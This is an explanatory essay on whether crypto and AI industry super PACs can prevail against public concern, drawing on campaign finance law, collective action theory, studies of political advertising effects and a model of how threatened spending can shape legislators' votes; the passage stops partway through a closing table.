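# Can technology industry super PACs prevail against public fear?

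## What is a super PAC, and what would it mean for one to work?

A super PAC is a US political committee that may raise and spend unlimited sums on elections but may not give money to candidates or coordinate its spending with them. The older political action committee (PAC) can give directly to candidates but is subject to contribution limits. Most early super PACs served one candidate or one party. In the 2024 elections the cryptocurrency industry ran a large super PAC of its own, and artificial intelligence companies and their investors soon followed, hoping to influence who would regulate them. According to *Crypto and AI's $250 million election goes sideways*, by the technology writer Molly White (2026), the two industries spent $250 million on the November 2026 midterm elections, in which Democrats won both chambers of Congress.

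Both industries face a large, wary and mostly unorganised public. It is hard to judge whether their money can prevail against that public, partly because people mean different things by prevailing.

### The legal vehicles

Federal law caps hard money, the contributions that go directly to a candidate. The Federal Election Commission (FEC)'s *Contribution limits for 2025–2026* allow an individual to give each candidate up to $3,500 per election, with the primary and general election counted separately. Torres-Spelliscy notes in *The Results of the Crypto Bro Elections* that companies may not give federal candidates anything from their own treasuries. Direct contributions are therefore nearly useless to a company with a billion dollars at stake in a bill.

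Independent expenditures are sums that a group spends for or against a candidate without coordinating with any candidate's campaign. In 2010, the Supreme Court held in *Citizens United v. FEC* that companies and unions may spend unlimited amounts this way. Later that year, in *SpeechNow.org v. FEC*, a federal appeals court struck down the cap on donations to groups that make only independent expenditures. The cap had been $5,000 a year from one person, PBS reported at the time.

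The Justice Department declined to appeal, expecting the ruling to affect only a small subset of contributions. But super PACs' share of federal election spending rose from less than 2% in 2010 to 23% in 2018, according to *Brief of Amici Curiae Political Scientists*, a Supreme Court filing by Baker, Boatright, Corrado and colleagues (2020). Groups devoted to a single candidate or party made three-quarters of all super PACs' independent expenditures between 2010 and 2018, and many had very close ties to the campaigns they helped. Jeb Bush was honorary chairman of one, Right to Rise, until his presidential campaign formally began. The group raised $121.7 million while the campaign raised $34.1 million, and Bush still lost the 2016 nomination.

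An industry super PAC backs both Republicans and Democrats, in primaries as well as general elections, and chooses them by their position on one issue. Public Citizen's *Corporate Supremacist Super PACs Drive $500 Million Midterm Spending Surge* (2026) traces this model to Fairshake, the crypto industry's network, and identifies Leading the Future, for AI, and Win for America, for online betting, as copies. Public Citizen campaigns against corporate money in politics, but its figures come from public filings. By the end of March, companies had reported spending $517 million on the 2026 federal midterms, more than in the whole 2024 cycle, and 57% of it came from crypto, technology and betting firms. Public Citizen's *New Report Exposes Unprecedented Corporate Spending in 2026 Midterm Elections* later put the corporate total at $646 million.

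These totals are minimums. Super PACs must name their donors, but a donor can be a nonprofit that does not disclose where its own money came from. Massoglia (2025) calculates in *Dark Money Hit a Record High of $1.9 Billion* that such nonprofits and shell companies put at least $1.9 billion into the 2024 federal elections, of which $1.3 billion went to super PACs. A voter who looks up who paid for an advertisement may find only the name of another organisation. The federal totals also exclude state elections. Public Citizen reports that Meta, the owner of Facebook, was putting a further $65 million into super PACs outside the federal system to oppose state legislators who favour regulating AI.

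The most recent change in the law is a Supreme Court ruling of 30 June 2026 that lets parties spend without limit in coordination with their own candidates (FEC, *Supreme Court finds limits on coordinated party expenditures unconstitutional*, 2026). The law firm Covington (2026) notes that the ruling leaves the caps on individual contributions to candidates in place and that companies may still fund outside groups. Industries therefore have the same reasons to use super PACs as they had in 2024.

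Since 1978, companies have also been free to spend without limit on ballot measures, which are laws or questions put directly to voters. The FEC's *First National Bank of Boston v. Bellotti* recounts the case. Massachusetts barred companies from spending on ballot questions that did not materially affect their business, and the law said that taxes on individuals never did. Five banks and companies wanted to advertise against a graduated income tax. The Supreme Court struck down the ban, reasoning that limits in candidate races guard against politicians owing favours to their donors, a danger that doesn't arise when the public decides directly. Massachusetts voters had already rejected the tax in November 1976, while the ban was still in force. The banks got the result they wanted without the advertisements, so a win for the richer side does not by itself show that its spending decided the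 vote.

### Who organises, and over what

People who fear for their jobs can found a super PAC on the same terms as a chipmaker, but they rarely do. *The Logic of Collective Action* (1965), by the economist Mancur Olson, explains why. Olson argued that a small group whose members each have a large stake in a policy (a concentrated interest) tends to organise, while a large group whose members each have a small stake (a diffuse interest) tends not to, even when the large group has more to gain in total.

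For example, suppose a law would cost five companies $1 billion each over its lifetime and benefit 250 million adults by $40 each. The public would gain $10 billion and the companies would lose $5 billion. Suppose too that either side could shift the chance of passage by ten percentage points with a $50 million campaign. Each company should be willing to pay for the whole campaign against the law, even if its four rivals contribute nothing, because it would spend $50 million to save $100 million on average.

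The campaign is a much better bargain for the public. Split evenly, it costs each person 20 cents and yields an average gain of $4. But one person's 20 cents improves the law's chances so slightly that the donor's own expected return is less than two millionths of a cent, and if the law passes, each person gets $40 whether or not they paid. It therefore makes sense for each person to keep the 20 cents. It may not even be worth anyone's time to find out that the law exists.

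Olson allowed that coercion can hold a large group together, as can benefits that only paying members receive, such as the insurance some unions offer. The political scientist Elinor Ostrom recorded that the argument without these exceptions became known as the "zero contribution thesis". As a universal claim it is plainly too strong, since people give to causes from which they gain almost nothing personally. The sociologist Pamela Oliver adds that larger groups also have more resources and more possible contributors. If a public of 250 million includes a few people willing to give millions, it does not need 20 cents from everyone.

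Something like this has happened with AI. Public Citizen records a $20 million pledge from the AI developer Anthropic to a group supporting legislators who favour regulation, and The Nation describes the nonprofit Public First Action as funded by the company. Anthropic is an unusual backer for a diffuse interest because such laws would bind it too. Olson's logic still seems safest as a prediction that the public's side will usually be short of money, with occasional large exceptions depending on who happens to care.

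The political scientist James Q. Wilson took the argument further by asking how people expect a policy's costs and benefits to fall. Each may fall on a few or on many, which gives four types of politics. According to Contemporary Thinkers' *The Politics of Regulation*, Wilson sent students into government agencies in the late 1970s to test the theory that industries capture their regulators, and developed this scheme in the last chapter of the 1980 book of the same name. The standard examples below come from a Stanford teaching page, *Wilson/Lowi typology and examples*. The placement of the industries is provisional.

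| Type of politics | Who benefits | Who pays | Standard example | Provisional cases |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Client | A few | Many | River and harbour works | Crypto's favoured rules; federal preemption of state AI laws |
| Entrepreneurial | Many | A few | Closing a loophole | Tobacco control; AI safety laws |
| Interest-group | A few | A few | Telecommunications | Ride-hailing companies against organised drivers |
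| Majoritarian | Many | Many | Welfare increases | None of these industries |

In client politics, the few who gain from a policy push hard for it, while the many who lose barely notice. Crypto fits this description to the extent that its firms want favorable rules while the risk of fraud or collapse is spread across the public. In entrepreneurial politics, a law would benefit many people, but the few who would lose have strong reason to fight it. Passing it therefore usually takes someone who can rouse the public, as Ralph Nader did over car safety in the 1960s. Tobacco control is the obvious example. In ride-hailing, companies face drivers' unions and taxi owners, and both sides try to win over passengers, a large third group.

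AI policy falls into more than one row. An AI safety law requires developers of the most capable models to do things like test them, publish safety plans or report incidents, so a few firms bear the costs of a widely shared benefit. Preemption, in which a federal law overrides state laws, would give those same firms a concentrated gain. If AI began to eliminate particular occupations, the workers in them would have a lot to lose and perhaps a union, and the contest would start to resemble the one over ride-hailing.

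It is fair to criticize the scheme for that slipperiness. In *Models of Regulation*, DeLong reviewed Wilson's book and found it "a bit shapeless", and the typology is easier to use for sorting past cases than for forecasting new ones. But it adds to Olson the idea that an issue can move from one type to another when people change their minds about who bears the burden.

### Concern and salience

Concern about an issue is different from its salience. Concern is the share of people who tell a pollster that the issue worries them. Salience is how much weight voters give the issue when they decide how to vote, and most opinion polls measure it poorly. Someone may sincerely report being frightened of AI and still choose a senator based on grocery prices.

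Crypto shows how wide the gap can be. Public Citizen's *Cryptobros United* (2024) cites a Pew survey in which 75% of the Americans who had heard of cryptocurrencies did not trust them to be safe and reliable. White's *Tech Influence Watch* reports a CoinDesk survey in which 73% of voters disapproved of government officials having business ties to crypto, but only 17% knew that the president had co-founded a crypto company. Such widespread disapproval could end careers if voters acted on it, but more than half of those surveyed did not know that the president was involved in the industry at all.

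These ideas suggest the hypothesis that money wins while an issue is obscure and loses its advantage once voters decide by it. A legislator who sides with an industry on an obscure bill loses hardly any votes and avoids an expensive attack campaign. The industry can campaign on whatever is popular. Fortune (2026) found that AI and crypto groups in the Illinois primaries of March 2026 ran advertisements that seldom referred to their industries and promised instead to fight the Trump administration. Once voters do care about the issue, siding with the industry loses a legislator votes, and the industry's donations give the other candidate something to campaign on. Fortune reports that the two industries' spending attracted criticism in those same primaries. *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms* (Sledge, 2026) reports that by October AI super PACs were changing tactics amid a bipartisan backlash. However,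 spending that attracts criticism can still win elections, and the new tactics might succeed.

The hypothesis would be wrong if industries kept winning on issues that clearly decided people's votes, or lost just as often on issues voters weren't following. Other causes can also produce results that seem to confirm it. 2026 was a good year for Democrats, so an industry that backed Republicans in close races was likely to lose with them whatever voters thought of its products. Heavy spending can also draw attention to an issue, so when the spending fails, it is hard to tell whether voters were already paying attention or started because of it.

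### Four ways to succeed

The most familiar claim about a super PAC is that its spending elected a candidate who would otherwise have lost. Testing this requires comparing the result with the same race without the money, which nobody can observe. Researchers instead use substitutes, such as polls taken before and after the advertisements, or similar races where the group did not spend.

Winning a ballot measure is clearer evidence of influence in one respect, because voters decide on the policy itself and not on a candidate's party or character. But there is still no way to observe how the vote would have gone without the spending, as the Massachusetts tax vote shows.

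Deterrence happens when a politician acts differently because they expect to be attacked, whether or not the attack happens. It leaves little trace because it usually results in a bill that no one introduces or a speech that no one gives. Astral Codex Ten, a blog, argues that the threat of spending by the pro-Israel lobby AIPAC is now enough to keep politicians in line. Public Citizen gives an example from crypto. After Fairshake pledged to spend in Maryland's 2024 Senate race, both leading Democrats voiced support for crypto, which neither had said much about before. This suggests deterrence, but the candidates had almost no earlier position to abandon, so a reversed vote would be much stronger evidence.

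A group can also change the text of a law. A company may fail to stop a bill and still get the penalties cut or the deadlines moved. Anyone can find such changes by comparing drafts, but it is harder to tell whether election spending caused them, because ordinary lobbying, a governor's own doubts or a good argument could each have the same effect.

A group can fail to change elections and still deter legislators from opposing it. Suppose makers of delivery drones spend $10 million to unseat a senator who has written a strict licensing bill. The senator led by six points before the advertisements and wins by six, and the press reports a humiliating defeat for the drone makers. But the bill still needs the approval of a 21-member committee, where 12 members had promised to support it. Four of the 12 hold close seats. They have just watched a colleague with a comfortable lead raise an extra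 $8 million to answer the attacks, and none of them could raise half as much. Two withdraw their support. That leaves the bill with ten votes, one short of a majority, and the chair never brings it to a vote.

The drone makers got what they wanted, although no voter changed sides. No law passed, so there is no text to compare. They succeeded because hardly anyone in those four states cared about drone licensing. If voters there had been following the bill, withdrawing from it would also have been risky, and the two members might have judged the advertisements the smaller danger.

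### Why win rates say little

Super PACs prefer to publish a win rate, the share of their candidates who won. A group can achieve a high win rate by backing candidates in safe seats, and most seats are safe. Torres-Spelliscy gives the re-election rate of incumbents in 2024 as 96.6%. A group that backed 90 such incumbents and ten candidates with even odds should expect about 87 wins from the incumbents and five from the rest, a win rate of 92%, even if none of its advertisements aired.

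A better measure counts only competitive races, those that independent raters call a toss-up or leaning to one side. Fairshake reported a win rate of roughly 92% for 2026. *How crypto and AI lost the midterms* (White, 2026) breaks this down into 74 wins in 74 races where Fairshake's candidate was the favourite and 10 wins in 18 competitive races. Eighteen coin tosses would produce ten or more heads about 40% of the time. Even a higher win rate in competitive races would not prove influence, because a group can wait for the polls and back whoever is ahead. Win rates also don't show where the money went. White found that most of the races crypto and AI groups entered in 2026 were safe, but nearly three-quarters of their spending went to the competitive ones.

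Spending on certain winners can make sense. Astral Codex Ten observes that members in safe seats want hard money because they can pass it on to colleagues or to their party, and FEC rules put no limit on transfers from a candidate's committee to a party committee. Members can't pass on a television advertisement that a super PAC has bought, so the group's benefit from buying it is less tangible. Baker and colleagues note that issue-oriented super PACs may spend in safe districts to gain access to legislators, and White thinks the spending both rewards loyalty and inflates the group's win rate. A higher win rate may increase the group's influence. White argues that much of the crypto groups' leverage in Congress comes from legislators' fear of their dominance, and a legislator who takes a 92% win rate at face value has reason to fear them.

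## How many votes does campaign advertising move?

Better-funded candidates usually win, but this is weak evidence that the money helped them, because donors like to back winners. Money also goes to close races. *Disclosure in Democracy* (Denes, Scanlon and Schulz, 2022) tracked spending by nonprofits with secret donors in the congressional elections of 2008 to 2018. These groups were about a third more likely to spend in support of a candidate if the race was competitive, and about 40% more likely to spend against one. A candidate in trouble can therefore attract heavy spending and still lose, which makes the spending look useless. Backing likely winners makes money look more effective than it is, while spending on close races makes it look less effective, and there is no reason to expect the two biases to cancel out.

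*The Effect of Television Advertising in United States Elections* (Sides, Vavreck and Warshaw, 2022) matched advertising records to county results in more than 4,500 races between 2000 and 2018. In presidential elections, a simple comparison of counties suggested that airing 100 more ads than the opponent added 0.158 percentage points to a candidate's share of the vote. The paper then compared neighbouring counties in the same state that sit on opposite sides of a television market's border. Campaigns buy ads for the whole market, so they have little reason to aim at these counties in particular. For example, Indiana and Cambria counties in Pennsylvania are both largely rural and both gave Mitt Romney about 58% of the vote in 2012, but Indiana gets its ads from Pittsburgh and Cambria from Johnstown and Altoona. The estimate fell to 0.018 points in this comparison, so almost nine-tenths of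 the apparent effect had come from where campaigns chose to advertise.

### General elections

Randomised experiments avoid the problem because chance decides who gets the campaign's message. In *The Minimal Persuasive Effects of Campaign Contact in General Elections*, Kalla and Broockman (2018) pooled 40 existing field experiments on mail, phone calls, canvassing and advertising, and added nine of their own with a national canvassing organisation. Their best estimate is that contact in the last two months before a general election has an average effect of roughly zero, persuading about one voter in 800. The most optimistic figure they think the earlier experiments could support is one in 175.

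They attribute this to the party label. By October most voters have heard all they want to hear about the candidates and can tell from the label which one they are likely to agree with, so a leaflet adds little. The exceptions they found, which they treat as tentative, involved candidates with unusually unpopular positions and campaigns that spent heavily on finding the few voters who might switch.

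Most of those experiments tested mail or conversations, but super PACs mostly buy ads. Only two of the late general-election tests in the pool involved television, each with a margin of error of roughly two points or more. In *The small effects of political advertising are small regardless of context, message*, Coppock, Hill and Vavreck (2020) showed people either real campaign ads or a car insurance commercial during 29 weeks of the 2016 presidential campaign, then asked how they would vote. Across 49 ads, 59 experiments and 34,000 people, the ads moved vote choice by 0.7 points on average, which is too little to distinguish from zero. Ads from outside groups had about the same effect as ads from the candidates, and attack ads had about the same effect as positive ones. People answered within minutes of watching, so a single viewing at home in September probably has less effect on votes.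 Coppock, Green and Porter (2022) examined precinct results after a randomised ad campaign and also found a small effect.

Such experiments can miss real but small effects. Sides and colleagues studied enough races to measure very small effects, and found that ads matter more in races for offices lower on the ballot. The ranges below cover the results of their two methods, one using all counties and the other only border counties.

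| Office | Points of vote share gained per 100 extra ads |
|---|---|
| President | 0.02–0.03 |
| Senate | 0.04–0.06 |
| Governor | 0.06–0.09 |
| House | 0.08–0.09 |
| State attorney general | 0.19–0.26 |
| State treasurer | 0.34–0.35 |

The likely reason is that voters know less about these candidates. In surveys from 2006 to 2018, 15% of respondents could not place presidential candidates on a scale from liberal to conservative, while 47% could not place House candidates. The ads seem to work by changing voters' minds. Sides and colleagues found little sign that the ads affected which party's supporters turned out.

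Denes and colleagues report a much larger effect for ads from undisclosed donors. In their study, 10% more ads were associated with 1.8% more votes. At that rate, a House candidate with 150,000 of 300,000 votes and 1,000 such ads would gain 2,700 votes, or 0.9 percentage points, from another 100 ads. That is about ten times what Sides and colleagues estimate for House races. The gap is hard to explain because both studies compare places along media-market borders. The smaller estimate seems safer to use because it comes from far more races and agrees better with the experiments.

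A well-funded group may beat these averages by testing its ads before airing them. Campaigns now do this routinely. Hewitt (2024) describes an archive from the testing firm Swayable that covers every Senate race rated a toss-up in 2020 and 2022. But if most ads have small effects, even the best of twenty will probably not have a large one.

### How fast the effects fade

In January 2006 the re-election campaign of Rick Perry, the governor of Texas, let researchers choose at random when and how heavily its ads would run in 18 of the state's media markets. The experiment, described in *How Large and Long-lasting Are the Persuasive Effects of Televised Campaign Ads* (Gerber, Gimpel and colleagues, 2011), used about $2 million of television and radio advertising, and daily telephone surveys tracked opinion in each market. Perry's standing rose by 4.73 points in the weeks when the television ads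 ran, according to *The Persuasive Effects of Televised Campaign Ads*, a summary by J-PAL, a research network that promotes randomised trials. A week later the effect was −0.17 points, effectively zero. Radio had no significant effect at any time.

J-PAL estimates that changing an opinion in this way costs under $5. Sides and colleagues estimate that gaining a vote in a Senate election costs about $200. The estimates come from different races and methods, but much of the gap is plausibly the cost of making the effect last until people vote. Sides and colleagues also found that ads in September and October affected results, but summer ads did not.

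Kalla and Broockman found the same decay in their own work. In Ohio's 2016 Senate race, canvassing in late August raised support for the Democrat by about six points, but the effect had disappeared by election day. If a super PAC bases its claims on a poll taken the week after a burst of advertising, it may be reporting a real shift that will be gone two weeks later.

### Primaries

In a primary, all the candidates belong to the same party, so voters can't choose by party, as most do in a general election. A voter may not recognise any of the names. An ad that calls one candidate a fighter and another corrupt might be most of what that voter ever learns about either.

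Kalla and Broockman tested this in a randomised comparison in North Carolina in 2016. Canvassers left literature on the same doorsteps about the race for governor, which had party labels, and a state Supreme Court race, which did not. Support for the recommended court candidate rose by about nine points. The estimate for governor was under four points and could easily have been chance. In Philadelphia's 2015 Democratic primary for mayor, the same organisation's canvassing raised support for its candidate by about 11 points, measured a week later. The estimate was still nine points in the final week of the campaign, but by then the survey was too small to rule out chance.

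Earlier experiments in primaries found an average effect of about 4.5 points, but the evidence is thin. There are only seven estimates, the uncertainty around the average runs from −1.4 to 10.4 points, and all seven concern mail, telephone calls or canvassing. Sides and colleagues excluded primary ads from their data. Industry super PACs most want to know what several million dollars of television advertising does in a House primary, but they have to infer it from other kinds of contact and other kinds of race.

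Coppock and colleagues tested television ads during the 2016 primaries and found that they moved opinions of the candidates slightly less than general-election ads did, if there was any difference. That counts somewhat against the theory, but these were presidential candidates, and the survey asked about voting in November. Voters already had opinions of Hillary Clinton and Donald Trump in April 2016. They are much less likely to have an opinion of a state senator running for an open House seat.

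### From effect sizes to votes

In a House primary with two candidates and 60,000 voters, a super PAC that reached half of the voters by mail would win 38 votes at the general-election rate of one per 800 people reached. The most precise of the primary experiments, which tested mail, found an effect of 1.4 points, which would win 420 votes. Because each of those voters switches from one candidate to the other, the margin would move by twice as many votes, 840, or 1.4% of the total. At the average effect of 4.5 points, the super PAC would win 1,350 votes and move the margin by 2,700, or 4.5% of the total, enough to overturn a result of 52% to 48%. With more than two candidates, the votes would come from several rivals, so the lead over any one of them would grow by less.

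In a Senate race with 3 million voters, a candidate who trails by one point is 30,000 votes behind. To win, the candidate needs just over 15,000 voters to switch, which is half a point of vote share. The figures from Sides and colleagues imply that this takes 900 to 1,300 more ads in each of the state's markets than the other side airs there over the last two months. At $200 a vote, switching those voters costs about $3 million.

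If the candidate trails by five points, 75,000 voters must switch, which would cost $15 million. An industry super PAC can afford that. But it would need an advantage of perhaps 6,600 ads in each market, when each side in a typical Senate race aired about 1,700 in total, and the opponent's allies would almost certainly respond with more ads. Sides and colleagues note that opponents typically match each other's advertising, and they saw signs of diminishing returns at very high volumes. Their prices are also from 2016, and stations may charge outside groups more than candidates, so a super PAC would now pay more than these sums.

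The House primary is also the better buy because $2 million comes to $33 per voter there, compared with 67 cents per voter in the Senate race. A group that wants a visible win for its money has the best chance in a low-turnout race for an open seat with little-known candidates.

### Outside spending after *Citizens United*

The studies so far measure the effect of an ad or a visit. Researchers can also measure what changed when the law began to let companies and unions spend. Before 2010, 23 states banned independent expenditures by companies and unions in state elections, and *Citizens United* voided all the bans at once. The other 27 states had no such ban, so they can serve as a comparison group.

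Klumpp, Mialon and Williams (2016), in *The Business of American Democracy*, found that the Citizens United ruling raised Republicans' chances of winning a state house seat by about four percentage points, and by ten or more in several states. Abdul-Razzak, Prato and Wolton (2020), in *After Citizens United*, also found gains for Republicans, along with more conservative legislatures. In a 2017 Monkey Cage article on their early results, *How Citizens United gave Republicans a bonanza of seats in U.S. state legislatures*, they put the gain at five percentage points in seat share and three to four in vote share. The gain in seat share reached as much as 12 points where unions were weak and companies strong, but they could detect no effect where unions were strong.

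These effects are large compared with those of a single ad. They could still be real, since hardly anyone knows their state representative and the money could support a whole slate of candidates. However, the ruling came in January 2010, ten months before a Republican landslide. If the 23 states would have swung harder to the Republicans than other states anyway, the estimates overstate the ruling's effect. The pattern with unions makes that less likely, because there is no obvious reason for a national swing to follow the local balance between unions and business.

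Other studies give less support to the idea that outside money decides elections. La Raja (2012), working with Brian Schaffner, studied state spending bans over several decades before the ruling and found that they made little or no difference to who won. Gulati and Farrar-Myers (2017), in *The Impact of Outside Group Expenditures in U.S. House Elections, 2010-2014*, found no statistical effect of outside spending in House races where an incumbent was running. That null result deserves less weight because the same problem of inference applies when groups rush to defend incumbents who are in danger.

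Even where the ruling changed who held office, it may not have changed policy. Slattery, Tazhitdinova and Robinson (2022), in *Corporate Political Spending and State Tax Policy*, used the same 23 states and found no detectable effect on tax rates, tax breaks or revenue ten years later. The electoral gains also went to one party. If an industry super PAC tries to elect friendly candidates from both parties, a study of party totals would miss its effect even if it succeeded.

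### Ballot measures

Ballot measures have no party label either, and experiments on them show clear effects. The average effect in Kalla and Broockman's pool is 3.2 points, with a range of uncertainty from 1.4 to 5.0. About half of the estimates come from Rogers and Middleton (2015), who studied a voter guide that an independent group mailed to randomly chosen precincts before Oregon's 2008 election. They compared the official results on all 12 statewide measures. The guide moved the vote by up to 2.8 points, which is a lot for a mailing, and its effect was clearly above zero on nine measures.

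Elisabeth Gerber's *The Populist Paradox* (1999) found that business groups had little success passing new laws by initiative, while their spending against measures was much more effective. The book is the usual source for the common claim that money can block a measure but can't pass one. The pattern is real, but it may not reflect how many votes the spending moved. Supporters of a popular measure can save their money, while supporters of a struggling one have to spend heavily and many lose anyway, so high spending in favour goes together with defeat.

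Later researchers tried to remove this distortion. *Is Spending More Potent For or Against a Proposition?* (Stratmann, 2006) compared how the same California measures fared in places that saw different amounts of advertising, and found that ads in favour worked at least as well as ads against. *Financing Direct Democracy* (De Figueiredo, Ji and Kousser, 2011) studied California measures from 1976 to 2004, using a statistical method meant to isolate spending that did not respond to a measure's prospects. It found that spending on both sides had strong effects, in opposite directions.

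So the claim is probably wrong about the effect of each dollar but still a fair guide to who wins. Opponents begin with an advantage unrelated to money, because they only have to raise doubts, and a voter in doubt can choose the law as it stands. Supporters have to collect signatures, defend every clause and win a majority. A company therefore depends less on money when it wants to stop a law by ballot than when it wants to write one, although with enough money it can do either.

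### When voters learn who paid

An ad's effect can depend on who is named as its sponsor. In *Attacks without Consequence?*, Dowling and Wichowsky (2015) showed people the same attack ad and varied only the sponsor. Voters tend to punish candidates for attacking, but they punished them less when an outside group ran the ad, most likely because many viewers did not connect the group with the candidate. This helps super PACs, which often run attack ads. Balles, an economist at the University of Basel, found that a higher proportion of advertising in races for governor was negative after *Citizens United*.

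In *Sponsorship, Disclosure, and Donors*, Ridout, Franz and Fowler (2015) tested whether disclosing a group's donors weakens its attack ads. An attack from an unknown group persuaded people more than the same attack from a candidate, apparently because the group seemed more credible. Telling people about the group's donors reduced that advantage until the two ads worked about equally well, but it did not make the group's attack backfire.

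Voters might react more strongly to AI or crypto companies than to the donors in these experiments, because many people tell pollsters they distrust both industries. But that distrust matters only if voters know who funded an ad, and they can rarely tell from the committee's name on the screen. The name "Leading the Future," for example, doesn't mention an industry. Somebody has to pay to inform voters, and in a low-turnout primary the candidate under attack may not have the money.

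## How can a threat to spend change policy without changing an election?

Campaign advertising changes few votes, but those few could defeat a legislator in a close race, who therefore has reason to avoid becoming a target. *The Iceberg Theory of Campaign Contributions* (Chamon and Kaplan, 2013) models how an interest group can benefit from that caution. The iceberg in the title is the group's money, most of which influences legislators without being spent.

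### The threat model

Two candidates compete for a seat. An interest group, such as the sugar industry, wants one policy and does not care who wins. Voters mildly dislike the policy, so a candidate who supports it loses votes, but campaign money wins votes. The group announces what it will pay each candidate and on what terms, and the candidates then decide how far to support the policy.

In earlier models, each candidate's payment depended only on her own position. Chamon and Kaplan let it depend on her opponent's position as well, so if a candidate refuses an interest group's offer, the group may fund her opponent. Suppose the group offers the stronger candidate $2,000 and threatens to give her opponent $10,000 if she refuses. Accepting puts her $2,000 ahead instead of $10,000 behind, a difference of $12,000. She will therefore support the policy as long as it loses her no more votes than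 $12,000 of campaigning would win.

The weaker candidate faces the same $10,000 threat. His rival gets $2,000 even if he cooperates, so refusing would leave him only $8,000 worse off, and he gives support worth $8,000. The group has spent $2,000 and received support worth $20,000 from the two candidates. In general, if the group pays a candidate P, pays the opponent Q, and would pay the opponent T after a refusal, the candidate gives support worth P + T − Q.

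In a close race, the group does not need to pay either candidate. Both support the policy to keep the $10,000 from going to their opponent, and both lose the same number of votes for doing so, so their chances of winning don't change. In a lopsided race, it makes sense to pay the favourite. Each dollar she receives increases her support for the policy by a dollar's worth and reduces the underdog's by the same amount, but the underdog will probably lose and be unable to enact the policy anyway.

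The model predicts that a group will never fund both sides of the same race, because the two contributions would cancel out. Chamon and Kaplan checked this in House elections from 1984 to 1990, using PACs that divided their money between the parties. Even in races where the winner got 51% or less, only about 5% of these PACs gave to both candidates. These contribution records are better evidence than the account by Scott Alexander, who writes the blog Astral Codex Ten, that the average PAC gives to both sides in tight races, which he based on conversations with consultants. The PACs also gave more to easy winners than to candidates in close races, as the model predicts. This is weaker support, because a group that only wanted meetings would also give to likely winners.

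Sugar industry PACs could threaten to spend far more than they gave. The federal sugar programme was worth about $1 billion to the industry in 1998, and the industry's PACs contributed $2.8 million over that two-year election cycle. Eleven of the PACs had at least $10,000 in reserve, the most that each could legally give a candidate, so every House winner faced the possibility of $110,000 going to an opponent. Across all 435 seats, those possible contributions total about $48 million, roughly 40 times what the sugar PACs gave House candidates.

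But the industry could make that threat everywhere only because it did not expect to carry it out. The sugar PACs together held $800,000 in reserve, enough to punish about seven members at $110,000 each. If 50 members had defied the industry together, most would have gone unpunished, so the threat depends on each member expecting the others to give in.

The model also assumes that the group would carry out its threat. Attacking a legislator who has already voted against the group costs money and cannot undo the vote. The attack is worthwhile only if other legislators are watching, which gives the group reason to choose a prominent target and spend lavishly, as Fairshake did against Katie Porter in California's 2024 Senate primary. The need to make threats credible may also explain why corporate spending has reached record levels since *Citizens United*. Chamon and Kaplan expected the ruling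 to increase interest groups' influence, but thought large groups might even spend less because threats alone could be enough. A new super PAC has no reputation for carrying out threats, so it probably has to spend money to establish one.

### Voters who care, and voters who might

Chamon and Kaplan treat the voter support a politician loses by backing the policy as fixed. *Legislators and Interest Groups* (Denzau and Munger, 1986) examines how that loss differs between districts. In its model, legislators want both votes and contributions, and how much money they require to help a group depends on what their voters think. A group gets the most for its money from legislators whose voters are indifferent. Voters who do care are therefore represented to some extent even if they never organise, because their opinions make their legislator's help too expensive.

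The protection is uneven, because an industry needs only enough votes to pass or block a bill and can look for them in the districts where voters care least. Where voters care more, a small sum from a group opposing the industry may be enough to keep a legislator on the voters' side, according to Wikisum's *Denzau and Munger*, a set of student notes on the paper.

Legislators also have to think about voters who are not paying attention yet. The political scientist Douglas Arnold made this the central idea of *The Logic of Congressional Action* (1990). According to Wikisum's *Arnold*, inattentive voters are more likely to start paying attention if a policy's effects are large, arrive soon and fall on people who live near one another, and if someone like Ralph Nader is there to complain. Voters must also be able to trace the harm to something their legislator did. Congressional leaders who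 want to pass an unpopular measure therefore try to make the harm hard to trace, for instance by putting the measure inside a huge bill with hundreds of other provisions.

Hamel, in *Traceability and Mass Policy Feedback Effects*, tested the idea on two job programmes from the 1930s. The Works Progress Administration, which hired people directly, won votes for the Democrats who had created it. The Public Works Administration, which subsidised jobs at private firms, had no detectable effect. But *The effect of policy traceability on legislative incentives* reports two survey experiments in which political elites cared whether a policy was traceable and prospective voters did not. Politicians may fear more blame than voters would assign, although voters might assign more for a real loss than for a hypothetical policy in a survey.

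The effects of a failed AI safety bill are hard to trace to a legislator. The accident it might have prevented could come years later, if at all, and a bill that dies in committee may leave no recorded vote. A lost job is much easier to notice, but still hard to connect to one legislator.

Culpepper (2011), in *Quiet politics and business power*, studied the rules on hostile takeovers in Europe and Japan. Takeovers can cost many people their jobs, yet the public rarely took notice of these rules, and organised managers largely wrote them. Culpepper's summary, in the chapter *Business Power and Democratic Politics*, is that "business power goes down as political salience goes up".

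This is close to the hypothesis that money wins while an issue is obscure, but Culpepper's book attributes managers' influence to lobbying capacity and the deference of legislators, and explicitly not to campaign donations. *Quiet politics* (2011), a review of the book, puts most weight on the managers' advantage in information. So an industry that funds a super PAC and then wins a quiet fight might have won it with lobbyists alone.

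### When the threat fails

Suppose a House member faces a primary with 60,000 voters and has to vote on a bill that an industry opposes. If she supports it, the industry's super PAC may spend $2 million against her. She expects that spending to move 1,200 voters to her opponent, which is within the range that experiments in primaries suggest. The group cannot attack everyone, so she puts the chance of an attack at 50%. She would therefore lose 600 votes on average by supporting the bill.

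Siding with the industry also loses her votes. Some people who want the bill will hear how she voted and desert her for it. On an obscure issue they might make up 0.3% of the electorate, or 180 people, so she does better to side with the industry, even if 70% of the district tells pollsters it wants the bill. On an issue that decides people's votes, they might make up 3%, or 1,800. She should then support the bill even if the attack were certain, because the attack would lose her only 1,200 votes.

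The threat works only if the legislator expects to lose more votes by defying the industry than by siding with it. If *p* is the chance of an attack, *A* the votes it would move, *N* the number of voters and *s* the share who would desert her for siding with the industry, she gives in when *pA* is greater than *sN*. Here *pA* is 600 and *N* is 60,000, so the threat stops working once *s* reaches 1%. If the industry also promised friendly ads worth 300 votes, supporting the bill would lose her those votes too, and the tipping point would rise to 1.5%.

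Suppose another group pledges to defend her if the attack comes, and its ads would win back half the voters she loses. Her expected loss from opposing the industry falls to 300 votes, and the tipping point falls to 0.5%. On the obscure issue, she would still lose fewer votes by siding with the industry, because she would lose only 180 by doing so. To change her choice, the defenders would have to win back more than 70% of the voters lost to the attack. But a fight between two super PACs may get people to notice the bill. If the share of voters who would desert her for siding with the industry doubled to 0.6%, or 360 voters, winning back half would be enough.

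| Situation | Votes lost by siding with the industry | Expected votes lost by supporting the bill | Her better choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Obscure issue, no defence | 180 | 600 | Side with the industry |
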